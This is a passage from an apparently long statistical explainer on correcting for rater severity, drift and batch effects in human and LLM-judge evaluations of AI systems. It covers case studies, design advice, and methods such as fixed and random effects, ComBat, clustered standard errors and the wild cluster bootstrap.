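The regression assumes that a reviewer's effect is the same in every batch. A test described in the first section rejected this assumption for the gap between A and B (p = 0.015). The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use only A's scores, which rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly faster than the adjusted index. The size of the improvement between two particular dates is less certain. On 10 August, B's scores were 0.68 below A's, compared with an average of 0.79. Using that day's gap reduces the improvement since 9 May from 0.48 to about 0.42.

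A's standard could also have changed. The gap was 0.53 in the 1 June batch and 0.89 in the 17 June batch. If that was more than chance, either at least one reviewer became stricter or more lenient within about two weeks, or the reviewers received different kinds of interviews. The scores aren't enough to tell which. But the gap was 0.66 when B started and 0.68 on 10 August, so between those dates both reviewers recorded almost exactly the same change in the agent.

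Neither check would detect a drift shared by A and B. If both had gradually become more lenient by 0.53 standard deviations, two-thirds of the difference between A and B, the agent need not have improved at all. Before 21 May, a change in A's standard alone could have produced the trend. Zhang and Esposito consider stable standards plausible because the checklist and the regular reviewers stayed the same, but this is an assumption. They could have tested it by having reviewers rescore some old recordings.

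Zhang and Esposito compare A and B on different interviews from the same batch, and assume that neither reviewer tended to receive the more difficult ones. B flagged fewer critical failures, so it is unlikely that B simply got worse interviews. But if B had taken over difficult interviews from A, A's remaining ones would have been easier, and A's average would have risen even if the agent had not improved. Someone looking only at A's scores would not see this mistake.

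The largest single step in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B arrived. The company logged no release to the live system in the preceding weeks. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the April release may have taken time to show its full effect, someone may have made an unrecorded change, or the candidates may have been different. Both A's and B's scores rose during this step, which would also fit the two reviewers having agreed to read the checklist more generously, though nothing in the study indicates that they did.

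There is better evidence that the interviews changed. Software and engineering jobs accounted for 17% of interviews in March and 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of the applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for those posted in August. These figures cover all of the company's interviews, not just the scored ones, because the scored recordings do not identify the job or the candidate. If the later candidates had better internet connections, for instance, the agent would have scored higher without any change to its software. The improvements were mostly in areas that engineers had worked on, which counts against this explanation, but they matched the engineers' work only roughly.

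### Evidence from outside the ratings

Complaints offer a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, support tickets about interviews grew more slowly than tickets about technical problems on the same system, so the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. Interview tickets also grew more slowly than the number of interviews, which roughly doubled.

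This is only weak evidence that the agent improved. If the comparison stops at the end of August, closer to the last full batch of ratings, the relative decline is 8% a month and no longer significant. Tickets per interview fell by 3.8% a month over the same period, which could easily be chance. The ticket records also begin too late to check whether the agent improved in the spring.

In another episode, it was hard to tell whether the product or the reviewer had changed. On a test version of the agent, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before the decline to 3.9 at its lowest, while the checklist scores barely moved. One reviewer had scored almost all of these recordings and might have become harsher or noticed a fault that the checklist didn't cover. A real fault seems more likely, because engineers were changing how the test version handled lost connections,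 and impressions of the live agent stayed flat. But the decline began about three weeks before the first of those changes was logged.

### How soon a score goes out of date

A company that stops evaluating gradually loses track of how good its agent is. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly this happens from the movements between batches, leaving out those that coincided with a release. The typical movement in one week was 0.086 standard deviations. Independent weekly movements add up as variances, so after h weeks

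uncertainty = √(variance of the last estimate + h × 0.086²)

The uncertainty is 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks, it is as large as the change around the April release, the largest of the three.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The estimate also depends heavily on the unexplained step in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for a separate jump at that point, the estimated weekly movement for the remaining batches fell to zero. If the reviewers caused part of that step, the agent's scores would stay current for longer than the estimated five weeks.

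### One firm, and an author who works for it

The study covers one agent at one company, and nearly all of its evidence about severity comes from two reviewers, so it can't show how much reviewers usually differ. Two other reviewers might have differed by only 0.1 standard deviations, in which case the raw averages would have been almost right.

One co-author, Mark Esposito, is also chief economist at micro1, according to his faculty page at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (*Professor Mark Esposito*) and his author profile at Tech Policy Press (*Mark Esposito*). The result favors his employer, since the raw scores show no progress and the adjusted scores show a good deal. This doesn't make the adjustment wrong. Readers can reproduce the arithmetic for 10 August from the published counts, and the simple average of A's scores points the same way. But outsiders can't easily check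 how the company assigned interviews to reviewers or whether its log of changes is complete. An analysis by people without ties to micro1 would carry more weight, preferably one that included some recordings both reviewers had scored.

### Correcting the ratings of AI summaries

Unequal severity can also distort a single study even when the raters stay the same throughout. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked for this in the news summary ratings mentioned in the first section, which OpenAI collected for a 2020 study.

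The summaries covered 639 news articles and came from 19 sources, most of which were versions of language models. One set was written by people, and another consisted of the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen trained raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. The data contain 6,312 ratings, and at least two people rated 371 summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater. Most raters had severities close to zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and prone to middling scores.

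The correction changed which AI system came first. In the raw averages, the T5 model led the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar news articles and then a model OpenAI had trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. T5 and the model trained on news summaries followed them. Several models near the bottom stayed there.

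Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the leading human-feedback model had received ratings from severe raters who avoided high scores, including rater 10. By their account, its raw average understated its quality, and a developer relying on OpenAI's ratings would have picked the wrong system.

However, part of the change did not come from the raters. As an intermediate step, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a similar statistical model without rater effects, and the leading human-feedback model still moved from third place to second. That move must come from how the statistical model converts points on the 7-point scale into an estimate of quality.

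A larger problem is that they fitted the model to each of the 19 sources separately, because a single model of all the sources could not be estimated. Setting the average severity to zero within each fit, as with unlinked groups of raters, would correct for differences among the people who rated one system, but not for one system's raters being harsher as a group than another's. Differences between groups are the ones most likely to put the systems in the wrong order.

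Separate fits can also remove real opinions. Suppose rater 10 is no stricter than anyone else but dislikes one system's style. In the fit for that system, all of rater 10's scores are low, so the model treats them as severity and raises the estimated quality to compensate. A fit that included all the systems could show that the rater was harsh on only one of them. The estimates are also noisy, because 6,312 ratings from 15 raters on 19 sources come to about 22 for each combination of rater and source.

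It is also unclear why the raters' severity distorted the raw ranking so much. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Differences in severity should then largely cancel out, as in Riley and colleagues' same-rater grouping. But the totals work out to only about ten ratings per article, so at most about half of the articles can have a complete set of 19. The missing ratings may have left some systems with harsher raters than others.

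A simple check would be to compare the systems only on articles for which one rater scored all the versions. If the human-feedback models also came first in that comparison, the corrected ranking would be much more convincing. The study shows that the ranking depends on the statistical treatment, but it doesn't establish which ranking is right.

### Replacing people with models

When a company replaces an AI judge with a new version, the scores can shift even if the work being graded has not changed. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer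 who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. (The extremes of 11 models would be expected to lie further apart than two people, but a comparison that allows for this still found the models' severity 8 to 15 times as variable.) The human scores of the Brazilian essays came from online correction services whose strictness is unknown, so it is uncertain how harsh or lenient each model really was, but this does not affect the 219-point range between them. The study did not find that correcting for severity changed which judges agreed best with people by more than chance would. Differences in severity matter most when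 a score has to mean the same thing across judges or versions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under one of the harsher models.

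## Detecting and correcting rater and batch effects in a new study

Scores in several of the studies above had to be corrected after grading. A team starting a new evaluation can avoid much of that work by deciding carefully who grades what. Suppose it compares two equally good chatbots, A and B, and a rater of average strictness would give each 3.5 out of 5. The team has four raters, R1 to R4, whose scores deviate from that average by −0.4, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.4.

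| Who grades A | Who grades B | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | R3, R4 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| R1, R2 | R2, R3, R4 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 0.38 |
| All four | All four | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the assignment alone creates a gap of half a point. When all four raters grade both chatbots, R1's harshness lowers both averages equally, so the gap disappears.

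In the second row, only R2 grades both. R2 gives each chatbot 3.4, so an analysis that allows for severity correctly finds no gap, but it relies on R2's scores alone. R1 never graded B, and R3 and R4 never graded A, so their scores can't separate a harsh rater from a bad chatbot. If R2 grades 50 answers from each chatbot and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the comparison is √(2/50), or 0.2, however many answers the others grade. If R2 dislikes B's style, that dislike also goes straight into the result. (The others can help if they grade some of the same answers as R2, because the team can then put their remaining scores on R2's scale.)

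### How a correction can remove a real difference

Now suppose B really is better by 0.5, so an average rater would give it 4.0. The team still splits the raters, but we also consider the case where the harsh pair grades B.

| Who grades A | Who grades B | True gap | Raw gap | Gap in z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | R3, R4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R3, R4 | R1, R2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The raw gap is too large in one case and too small in the other. Z-scores give zero in both, and would do so if B were better by 2 points, because subtracting a rater's average also removes the quality of the only chatbot that rater graded. (In the translation contests, z-scores did less harm because most raters saw a mixture of systems.)

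### Assigning the work

Choosing at random which two raters grade A does not solve the problem. Of the six possible pairs, two produce a false gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other, two produce a gap of 0.3, and two produce none. These errors average out to zero over many studies, but the team is running only one.

It is better for every rater to grade both chatbots, preferably on their answers to the same questions. The team should still assign questions to raters at random, since a rater who receives all the hard ones will look harsh. Each rater should also see the answers in a separately shuffled order, without labels showing which chatbot wrote them. Song and colleagues reshuffled the three AI systems' programs for every task, so raters couldn't tell from a program's position which system wrote it.

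If nobody has time to grade everything, neighboring panels can share several raters, so that no link between panels depends on one person. If even that is impossible, for example because the team graded A in March and will grade B in September with different people, the remaining option is to use anchor items. These are a fixed set of answers that the team mixes, unmarked, into everyone's work.

Anchors require a fair amount of extra grading. Suppose R1 and R2 grade 50 of A's answers each, R3 and R4 grade 50 of B's each, and all four also grade the same anchors. The difference between the two pairs' average scores on the anchors estimates their difference in severity. The team subtracts this estimate from the raw gap between A and B. If, apart from differences in severity, each rater's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, the results are as follows.

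| Anchors | Extra gradings | Error in the severity correction | Standard error of the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

If each rater had graded 25 answers from each chatbot, the standard error would have been 0.14 with no extra gradings. Anchors are therefore for teams that can't split each rater's regular gradings between the chatbots. The anchors should cover the whole range of quality and come from both chatbots, because a team that used only A's answers couldn't detect that R3 is unusually fond of B's style.

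Whatever the design, the team should record who gave each score, in which session, in what order and next to which other answers. This takes almost no effort, and most of the checks and corrections below require it.

### Checking for differences between raters

The simplest check is to compare raters' averages on the answers they share. Sessions can be compared the same way. If one panel's average on the anchors is 3.6 on Monday and 3.3 on Thursday, differences in the answers can't explain the drop. But a few anchors are not enough to detect such a drop in a single rater. With the scatter of 0.7 assumed above, the difference between one rater's two averages on 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/20), or 0.22, so a drop of 0.3 could be due to chance.

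A permutation test can show whether differences between raters are larger than chance would produce. For each of 100 answers that all four raters graded, a computer shuffles the four scores among the raters. It then recalculates each rater's average, and repeats this thousands of times. If the raters were interchangeable, their real averages would be spread out about as much as the shuffled ones. In the example, most shuffled averages would lie within 0.15 of the common mean, so R1's average, 0.4 below it, and R4's, 0.4 above it, would stand out.

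The shuffling must stay within each answer because all four scores for an answer rate the same work. If the raters had graded different answers and a manager had sent the difficult ones to R1, shuffling all the scores together would make R1 seem severe only because R1's answers were difficult.

The team can also estimate variance components, as in a G study, to see how large the differences are. With only four raters, the estimate for severity will be rough. Their deviations have a standard deviation of 0.34, but if severity follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across raters in general runs from 0.19 to 1.26.

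### Hidden repeats

Showing raters items they have already rated, without telling them, can reveal inconsistency and drift, but it can also miss problems, as a study from October 2026 shows. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) examined the phrase "rather than" in natural language processing (NLP) papers, where it has become much more common since 2019. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, with options for unsure and unreadable ones. They worked in two batches on different days and saw the uses in random order, without knowing whether a paper dated from 2019 or 2026.

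In each batch, 40 uses from early in an annotator's list appeared again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeated uses the same label both times, and the other did so for 67. Few of the changes involved "annoying", the label that mattered. The first annotator switched to it three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away from it. On this evidence, neither annotator's standard had drifted.

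Yet the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with a flat rate within each batch. The repeats couldn't detect this jump because both showings of a use fell in the same batch. There were also too few repeats, since a rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four labels out of 80, even if the second showing had come on the later day. Some of the jump may be luck, because the two batches contained different uses. It is only borderline significant on the published rates.

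Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that drift matters less for comparisons than for absolute rates, since uses from both years appeared in shuffled order. In both batches, this annotator found more uses annoying in the 2026 papers than in the 2019 papers, but the difference grew from 5.6 points to 10.0. The annotator marked none of the 2019 uses as annoying in either batch, and when one group's scores are already at the end of the scale, a change of standard can move only the other group's scores.

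To catch a change like this, a team should repeat items both within a session, to measure noise, and across sessions, to measure noise and drift together.

### Testing the gap between the chatbots

A permutation test can also compare the chatbots, provided that it shuffles whatever the team assigned at random. In the split design, the team assigned raters to chatbots, so the test should shuffle raters rather than individual scores. If each rater graded 50 answers, there are 200 scores, and shuffling them individually would make the false gap of 0.5 look highly significant (p < 0.001). Shuffling the raters gives only six arrangements, two of which have a gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other, so p = 2/6 ≈ 0.33.

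No result from this study could have produced a smaller two-sided p-value. With three raters per chatbot, there are 20 possible arrangements of the raters, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four, there are 70 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.03. A team with separate raters for each chatbot therefore needs at least four per chatbot for this test to reach the usual 5% level, however many answers the raters grade.

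If all four raters grade both chatbots, each rater has a gap between their scores for B and A. If the chatbots are equally good and raters' preferences are as likely to favor one as the other, each gap could equally well have had the opposite sign. The team can test all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six raters. Swapping the labels A and B separately for each pair of answers gives a much more sensitive test, but it only shows whether these four raters prefer B, not whether other raters would.

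### Fixed effects and random effects

When raters overlap only partly, the team has to adjust the scores. Fixed effects, the method used for the Old Bailey juries, gives each rater a separate severity, which can take any value. The estimated gap between the chatbots then comes entirely from comparing scores given by the same rater. This works even if a manager assigned the strictest raters to chatbot A, as long as some raters graded both chatbots and each rater was equally strict with both.

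A random-effects model adds an assumption. It treats the raters' severities as draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, and as unrelated to which chatbot a rater graded. Extreme estimates based on little evidence then shrink toward the average:

estimated severity = w × the rater's observed deviation

w = variance of severity / (variance of severity + variance of noise / number of scores)

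If severity has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, then w is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1) = 0.47 for a rater with 10 scores. A rater who seems 0.4 too harsh is therefore estimated to be 0.19 too harsh after 10 scores and 0.33 too harsh after 50. Fixed effects would give an estimate of 0.4 in both cases.

When raters barely differ, shrinkage remains strong even with a lot of data. Song and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.0014 between raters and 2.80 for everything else, which gives a w of only 0.38 for a rater with 1,242 scores.

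The two methods also disagree about the comparison in which only R2 graded both chatbots. If each rater grades 50 answers from each assigned chatbot, and severity has a standard deviation of 0.34, the results are:

| Method | Estimated gap (true gap 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.38 | – |
| Random effects | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Fixed effects | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The random-effects model uses the difference between R1's scores for A and the scores that R3 and R4 gave B as weak evidence about the chatbots. This makes the estimate slightly more precise, but brings back some of the false gap. Such errors would average out over many studies if the team had assigned raters to chatbots at random, but not if the strict raters had volunteered for A.

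In the fully split design, a fixed-effects model cannot estimate the gap. If the team already knows how much raters vary, a random-effects model gives the raw gap of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.37. That estimate is a valid summary if the team chose the raters at random, but it leaves the gap uncorrected.

Both methods assume that severity is constant. Zhang and Esposito warn that if it differs between types of failure, a single correction can lead a company to repair the wrong part of its system.

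### ComBat, a correction from genomics

Biologists face a similar problem when they measure the activity of thousands of genes in many tissue samples. They process the samples in batches, and each batch shifts the measurements somewhat. ComBat, a widely used correction, estimates the shift for each gene in each batch and removes it. A batch of ten samples gives only a rough estimate for any one gene, so ComBat uses empirical Bayes, which adjusts each gene's estimate using the estimates for the other genes in the same batch.

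In an evaluation, panels would take the place of batches and scoring criteria the place of genes. Suppose a panel seems 0.8 points too low on tone, with a standard error of 0.3, while its average shift over all criteria is −0.3. If its true shifts vary between criteria with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate for tone keeps 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or 31%, of its distance from the average. The corrected shift is −0.3 − 0.31 × 0.5 = −0.45. Ordinary random effects would have pulled it toward zero, the severity of an average panel. ComBat pulls it toward what is typical of this panel. (It also adjusts for differences in spread.)

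This relies on a panel's shifts being similar across criteria. With thousands of genes, there is enough data to estimate how similar the shifts are. An evaluation with nine criteria provides far less data for that estimate, and severity can vary widely between criteria, as it did for the AI interviewer.

| Method | Assumption about severity | Where extreme estimates move |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Constant for each rater | They stay where they are |
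| Random effects | Also follows one distribution, unrelated to the system graded | Toward the average rater |
| ComBat | Constant within a batch, and similar across criteria | Toward the batch's own average shift |

### Over-correction when panels and systems are unbalanced

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, describe two ways batch-effect corrections go wrong when the groups a researcher wants to compare are unevenly distributed across batches.

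The first is a milder version of what z-scores did in the split design. A team might subtract each panel's average from that panel's scores. If one panel graded mostly B's answers and B is better, its average is high partly because of B, so the subtraction removes some of B's lead. With two equal-sized panels and a true gap of 0.5, the remaining gap is 4p(1 − p) × 0.5, where p is the share of A's answers that the first panel grades and 1 − p is its share of B's.

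| First panel's share of A's answers | Its share of B's answers | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.38 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.28 |
| None | All | 0.00 |

With three or more systems, the same correction can create a difference between equally good systems. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is one point worse. One panel grades equal numbers of answers from A and C, and the other grades equal numbers from A and B. The first panel's average is half a point lower because of C, so the correction raises A's scores from that panel by half a point relative to the second panel's scores. Averaged over both panels, A now leads B by 0.25 points.

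The usual remedy is to estimate the panels' shifts and the gap between systems together, then remove only the shifts, which gives the right gap on average. The second problem arises when someone then analyzes the corrected scores as if there had been no panels.

Suppose the first panel grades 20 answers from A and 100 from B, the second grades 100 from A and 20 from B, and grades have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between A's and B's mean grades within each panel has a variance of 1/20 + 1/100 = 0.06. The average of the two differences has a variance of 0.03, so its standard error is 0.17. An analyst who sees only the cleaned file, with 120 answers per chatbot, would calculate √(2/120), or 0.13. With that smaller standard error, two equally good chatbots would appear significantly different about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting ten times as many answers would not change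 the 14%, because both standard errors would shrink by the same factor.

Nygaard and colleagues found a drastic case in a published comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The laboratory had processed the samples on 17 chips with room for six each, and several chips held only one of the two drugs. When they corrected the data with ComBat, telling it to preserve the differences between treatments, and then ran the comparison, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they put the chips into the same model as the drugs, only 11 did. (The original analysis had also prepared the data differently, so its own count of several hundred isn't directly comparable.)

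Later work attributes the problem to correlated errors. The estimate of a batch's shift contains some error, and subtracting that estimate gives every sample in the batch the same error. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* proposes calculating the resulting correlations from the study design and using them in the later analysis. Simulations in *Simulating ComBat* suggest that a balanced design reduces the problem but does not always remove it. With no real effects in the data, p-values should have averaged 0.5, but those from one implementation of ComBat averaged 0.31 in an unbalanced design and 0.41 in a balanced one.

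The simplest safeguard is to estimate the effects of systems, raters and panels in one model, instead of correcting the scores first and analyzing them afterward. A team that must work in two steps can use a test from Nygaard and colleagues. The team replaces all the scores with random numbers, keeps the real assignment of answers to panels, and runs the entire analysis many times. If much more than 5% of the runs find a significant difference, the method produces too many false positives.

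### Why standard errors fail with few raters

Even a correct estimate needs a standard error that accounts for raters who each score several answers, usually one clustered by rater. For each rater, the analyst adds up the residuals (each score minus the average for its chatbot) and squares the total. A rater who errs in the same direction on every answer produces a large total, so consistent errors raise the standard error more than independent ones do.

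In the earlier split design with equally good chatbots, each rater grades 50 answers. A averages 3.25, with R1's scores averaging 0.15 below that and R2's 0.15 above. Each rater's residuals therefore sum to ±7.5 (50 × 0.15). The squares of these four sums add up to 225. Each chatbot has 100 scores, so we divide by 100² to get 0.0225. Multiplying by 4/3, the usual adjustment for a small number of raters, gives 0.03, and the square root is 0.17.

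That is far too small. The four raters' deviations have a standard deviation of 0.34. If this is typical, the gap between two equally good chatbots with two raters each would also vary by about 0.34 from study to study. The calculation leaves out half of this because it measures R1's and R2's deviations from A's average, which comes from their own ratings. Their shared harshness of 0.25 is therefore counted as part of A's estimated quality. If each chatbot had only one rater, all the totals would be zero, and so would the standard error.

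*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), explains the same failure for policies that affect only a few regions. If a policy affects only one, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Adding more regions that the policy doesn't affect does not help, just as hiring more raters for A would not help if B had only one.

The choice of method decides whether the false gap of 0.5 looks convincing:

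| Method | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 200 scores as independent | 0.14 | Below 0.001 |
| Cluster by rater, normal distribution | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| Cluster by rater, t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Jackknife by rater, same t-distribution | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| t-test on the four raters' averages | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Shuffle raters between chatbots | – | 0.33 |

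The jackknife leaves out one rater at a time and measures how much the gap changes. Without R1, for example, A's average rises to 3.4 and the gap falls to 0.35. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife usually gives the most reliable clustered standard error, though the estimate can still be too small when very few raters grade one of the systems.

No number of raters guarantees that standard errors clustered by rater will be reliable. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, ordinary clustered errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in others. Unequal workloads are a major cause of this unreliability. In one simulation they cite, a single cluster out of 201 held half of the data, and tests at the 5% level found a nonexistent effect nearly half the time. A crowdsourced evaluation in which one worker supplies half the ratings would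 resemble that case.

The team must also choose what to cluster by. If raters discuss answers in panels before scoring them, the discussion affects all of the panel's scores, so the team should cluster by panel. Scores can also be grouped by both rater and question, for instance when several people grade answers to the same prompt. Two-way clustering handles this by adding the variance clustered by rater to the variance clustered by question, then subtracting the variance clustered by rater-question combination, which would otherwise be counted twice.

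A team can test its choice of method with what economists call a placebo regression. It takes the scores for one chatbot, divides the raters at random into two groups, and pretends that each group graded a different system. A sound method should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. In the example, where four raters grade 50 answers each, a method that treats the scores as independent would find a significant difference for four of the six possible divisions.

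### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the wild cluster bootstrap almost routinely, at least as a check on other methods. It asks how large a gap would look if the systems were equal and raters varied as much as they seem to:

1. Fit the model on the assumption that the systems are equally good. In the example, this means predicting 3.5 for every answer.
2. Calculate each score's residual from that prediction.
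3. Toss a coin for each rater. If it lands heads, keep all of that rater's residuals, and if it lands tails, reverse their signs.
4. Add the residuals back to the predictions to make a new set of scores.
5. Calculate the gap between the systems in the new scores and divide it by its clustered standard error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times (9,999 is a common choice). The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this ratio is at least as large as in the real data, ignoring its sign.

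Reversing the signs of all of a rater's residuals together preserves any correlation that the rater's habits create among them. A poor standard error also does less harm here than in an ordinary test, because the same flaw affects both the real ratio and the simulated ones. Step 1 matters too, because R1's deviation is the full −0.4 when measured from 3.5 rather than from each chatbot's own average.

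With four raters, the coins can fall in only 16 ways. In the example, two of the 16 produce a ratio as large as the real one, so p = 2/16, or 0.125. This is also the smallest value the test can give, as with the reversed signs in the permutation test. Multipliers with more than two possible values allow more combinations but don't add evidence beyond that from the four raters.

The bootstrap has limits with many raters too. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the coin-tossing version can fail, however many clusters there are, if a few have totals so extreme that the variance is infinite. For less extreme cases, such as few clusters or very unequal ones, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) combined the bootstrap with the jackknife in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, and the resulting versions were much more reliable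 in their simulations.

### What each design can estimate

The table assumes that each rater is equally strict with both systems and that the team assigned answers to raters at random.

| Design | Gap between the systems | Differences in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate raters for each system | Mixed with severity; raters drawn by lot allow a test, which needs at least four per system | Only among raters of the same system |
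| Separate raters and shared anchor items | Yes, with added error from the anchors | Yes, on the anchors |
| One rater grades both systems | Yes, from that rater's scores alone | Yes, but raters of different systems can be compared only through the shared rater |
| Overlapping panels | Yes, with more error the longer the chain of links | Yes, if the links are strong |
| All raters grade both systems | Yes, for these raters; a claim about other raters needs at least six for a sign test | Yes |
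| All raters grade both, with repeats across sessions | Yes, as above | Yes, including drift |
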